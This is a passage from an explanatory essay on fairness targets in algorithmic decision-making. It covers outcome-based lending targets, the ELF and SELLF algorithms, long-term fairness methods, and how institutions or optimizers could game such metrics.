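Wind carries the pollution from each plant to many communities, so a scrubber can't help one group alone. Almost all the installations were estimated to reduce deaths, but the high-poverty group benefited less. The fair policy minimized the difference in benefit between the two groups within a budget, while staying approximately Pareto efficient. It gave the low-poverty group less benefit than the policy that saved the most lives overall did.

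Kim and colleagues then required the low-poverty group to benefit at least as much as it would under the life-saving policy with a budget of 20%, where 100% would pay for scrubbers at every plant. With this guarantee, the fair policy needed a budget of at least 30% and left a larger disparity than it did without the guarantee. Matching the benefit from a 50% budget took at least 60%, and the disparity grew further. Scrubbers for every plant would cost about $49 billion, so each extra 10 percentage points costs nearly $5 billion. The exact cost of the guarantee is uncertain because the researchers tested budgets mostly in steps of 10 points, and the estimated benefits depend on their model of how pollution affects deaths.

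The guarantee widened the disparity because it protected people in the low-poverty group from losing some of the health benefit. Judged by the disparity alone, the policy would look worse with the guarantee. Whether protecting the low-poverty group is worth billions of dollars depends on what else the money could do, including for the high-poverty group.

### Aiming at the later outcome

The targets so far concern decisions or prediction errors. Liu, Dean and colleagues, who introduced the outcome curve, also suggest making the later outcome the objective:

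maximize Δμ in group A, subject to profit lost on group A ≤ δ

Here Δμ is the average change in the group's credit scores, and δ is the most profit the bank will give up. The solution is to approve people from the highest score down until the curve peaks or the bank reaches its limit on lost profit, whichever comes first.

In the worked lending example with 1,000 applicants in each group, raising group A's approval rate from 20% to β costs the bank 2,500(β − 0.2)², so reaching the peak at 33% costs about 44. The table compares this with the other policies, assuming that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150.

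| Policy | Group A loans | Group B loans | Profit | Average score change, A | Average score change, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No target | 200 | 800 | 500 | +10.5 | +42.0 |
| Demographic parity | 320 | 320 | 320 | +12.5 | +21.1 |
| Floor of 47% | 468 | 800 | 320 | +10.4 | +42.0 |
| Outcome target, profit limit 10 | 263 | 800 | 490 | +11.9 | +42.0 |
| Outcome target, profit limit 44.5 or more | 333 | 800 | 456 | +12.5 | +42.0 |

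The outcome target gives group A the same average gain as parity at about a quarter of the cost to the bank, and group B loses nothing. The target also doesn't depend on group sizes, so it would stop at 33% even when group A is such a small minority that parity overshoots the peak.

But the bank has to know how getting a loan, rather than being refused, changes a borrower's score. Suppose it believes that defaulting lowers a score by 150 points when the true figure is 300. It would still approve 33% of group A, and the group's average gain would be 4.2 points, compared with 7.5 with no target. So an outcome target based on a wrong estimate can cause the relative harm it is meant to prevent.

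Credit scores can also miss a loan's benefits. The South African loans helped borrowers without changing their scores. A bank could measure income, hunger or health instead, but that takes longer and costs more, and the bank still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

Some institutions can build the social goal into the system from the start. Baumann describes a project with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that uses machine learning to direct outreach for rental assistance. A public agency like this doesn't have to weigh tenants' welfare against profit, but it still has to predict whom the assistance will help.

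### Learning the later outcome from records

ELF, an algorithm by Weber and colleagues, doesn't require a formula for how decisions affect people. It learns from records of past decisions and their consequences, such as each applicant's savings rate two years after a bank decided on a loan. The institution sets a minimum average outcome τ for each group, for example the average under its current model. ELF then guarantees that

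probability of returning a model whose average outcome for the group is below τ ≤ δ

where δ here is a risk the institution chooses, such as 10%.

The records show what happened under the old model, so ELF reweights them to estimate what would happen under the new one. Suppose the old model approved a certain type of applicant 50% of the time, and the new one would approve them 80% of the time. ELF gives each approved applicant's outcome a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each refused applicant's outcome a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. It uses one part of the data to choose a candidate model and the rest to test it. If the test can't establish with enough confidence that the group's average outcome will be at least τ, ELF returns "No Solution Found".

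The old model must therefore have had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. A bank that has always refused everyone below a fixed cutoff has no records of what happens when it lends to them. It would first have to approve some at random, as the South African lender did.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in the US foster care system. The model predicted which Black and White youths would have a full-time job after leaving care. In 500 trials at each amount of data, ELF never returned a model that broke the limits. Three existing fair-training methods, which enforced targets such as demographic parity and equal opportunity, always returned models that broke the limit for Black youths, and often or always broke the limit for White youths.

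With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the other methods, but this gap shrank with more data. ELF returned a model 91% of the time with about 4,100 records and never with fewer than 1,000. When predictions had less influence on the later outcome, ELF needed more data and lost more accuracy.

The later outcomes in this test were synthetic. The researchers calculated each person's outcome as a weighted sum of that person's prediction and random noise, with a weight of 0.9 on the prediction in the main experiment. On average, then, the limit only required the new model to give each group positive predictions at least as often as the old one did. In this setup a positive prediction never hurts anyone, so the experiment couldn't test whether ELF would avoid lending past the peak of an outcome curve.

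The guarantee also assumes that the world hasn't changed since the institution collected its data. Weber and colleagues point out that this is a particular problem for delayed outcomes, because measuring them takes years. If τ is the average under the current model, ELF only has to avoid making things worse, so a group that the current model already harms could go on being harmed.

### Steering toward a long-run state

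Other researchers set targets that cover many rounds of decisions. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* gives the usual form of the problem as maximizing the total reward over all rounds while keeping a running total of fairness above a minimum. The institution can then accept a worse result now for a better one later.

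Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) show in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* that a system can learn how a population responds and move it toward a better equilibrium by giving up some profit or fairness in the short term. They tested this on simulated populations that started from real data. Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023) similarly find in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias* that fairness and the institution's benefit conflict in the short term but align in the long term. A real lender would have to learn by trial and error on actual borrowers, and the people who bear the early losses may not be the ones who benefit later.

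*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) avoids delayed harms by first estimating how decisions change people. The institution then describes the long-run state it wants, and an optimizer searches for one fixed policy that leads to that state from any starting point. If no such policy exists, the institution learns that it cannot reach its goal.

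Even a long-run goal can cause leveling down if the goal is to close a gap between groups. In the repeated lending example, group A settled at 50% qualified and group B at 75%. In the version where loans help unqualified borrowers, group A would settle at 67% if the bank approved everyone in it, so it could never reach group B's level. The bank could equalize the groups only by also refusing a quarter of group B's qualified applicants, which would lower group B to 67%. Rateike and colleagues' method can instead maximize the qualified share of the whole population without the bank losing money. That goal gives the bank no reason to hold group B back.

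One simulation study used American credit scores to compare lending policies over 200 rounds. A policy aimed at long-run equal opportunity earned almost as much as one that maximized profit. Policies retrained for fairness in every round were less stable and reached equal opportunity by lending to everyone. However, defaults did not change borrowers' scores in these simulations, so the study left out the main way that excess lending causes delayed harm.

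The policy that maximized qualifications had a smaller gap in true positive rates than the equal-opportunity policy for about the first 40 rounds, but a much larger one afterward. An evaluation of this gap after 20 rounds would have ranked the two policies opposite to their long-term order. Rateike and colleagues note that few datasets follow people over time, and that an institution would have to recalculate its policy if people began to respond differently.

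Later methods address a problem in measuring the gap. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out that if a bank calculates equal opportunity only from the records of people it approved, the gap is always zero. The paper also notes that earlier algorithms, including a 2025 method by Lear and Zhang that minimizes the total gap over time, assumed the bank knows who would have repaid.

A bank can fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but an optimizer can exploit errors in those predictions. Suppose 75% of group B and 50% of group A would repay, and the bank approves exactly those people. If its predictions overstate repayment by 10 points among the refused half of group A, the measured gap in repayment rates between the groups is 20 points instead of 25. A system rewarded for a smaller gap could learn to refuse more people in group A wherever the predictions are too optimistic.

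The paper's algorithm, SELLF, limits how far such errors can distort the measured gap. It also approves more applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, so that the bank learns about people it would otherwise refuse. In simulated lending, SELLF's gap in true positive rates was 3 points. Four methods that used only the approved borrowers' outcomes had gaps of 30 to 41 points, although three of them had a fairness goal. The bank started with 1,000 units of money, and its average balance was 1,246 under SELLF, compared with about 1,625 under the other methods. In simulated school admissions, SELLF's gap was 12 points, and no method met the target of 5.

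SELLF also has to experiment on applicants, which, according to the paper, may be unacceptable when the stakes are high. It still targets a gap between groups, so its better measurements don't remove the incentive to level down.

### How institutions could game the new targets

Each of these targets can become a new proxy, which an institution meets without preventing the harm. A bank could meet a floor on approvals by making loans too small to be useful, and a hospital could meet a floor on recall by flagging every patient. A minimax rule protects only the groups that someone has defined. If a hospital combines a small, badly served group with a larger one, errors on the smaller group barely affect the combined result. An institution judged on its applicants' average outcome can improve that average by discouraging the people with the worst prospects from applying.

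A regulator could prevent some of these harms by combining a floor on approvals with a minimum loan size, or a floor on recall with a limit on false alarms. For an outcome target, it could fix in advance whose outcomes count, and include people who were refused or who left. But each added rule requires more information, and the regulator has to foresee the problem.

The alternatives also require someone to choose a floor or a profit limit, and the data alone cannot determine the right one. A parity target appears to avoid this choice because zero is an obvious goal for a gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider having to choose an advantage, because it makes people discuss how much harm is acceptable in each case. It is an advantage only if the people affected have some say, since a bank that sets its own floor will probably choose one that costs it little.

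### What a parity gap is still good for

Measuring gaps between groups is still an easy way to find out where a problem may lie. In the cancer-screening example, the gap in recall gives the hospital good reason to investigate. The system may have learned from too few images of group A, in which case more images would help, or from faulty labels, which could be corrected. The images may also contain less information about the disease in that group, and the hospital might then need a different test. A fairness constraint would treat all three problems the same way. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that some of the best remedies, such as collecting new data or paying for more screening, are outside the model, so they aren't available to a method that has to work with existing data.

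Something can be wrong even when the gap is small or favors the disadvantaged group, as the health-care case showed. A hospital could also compare illness among patients with the same score, and a bank could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse.

The gap between groups' rates is most informative when nobody is optimizing it. A regulator could hold the institution to a floor or an outcome target and treat a large gap as grounds for an inquiry. But if an inquiry is burdensome, the institution again has a reason to close the gap in the easiest way. To see how the institution closed it, the regulator would also need each group's rate and the number of people selected, before and after any change.
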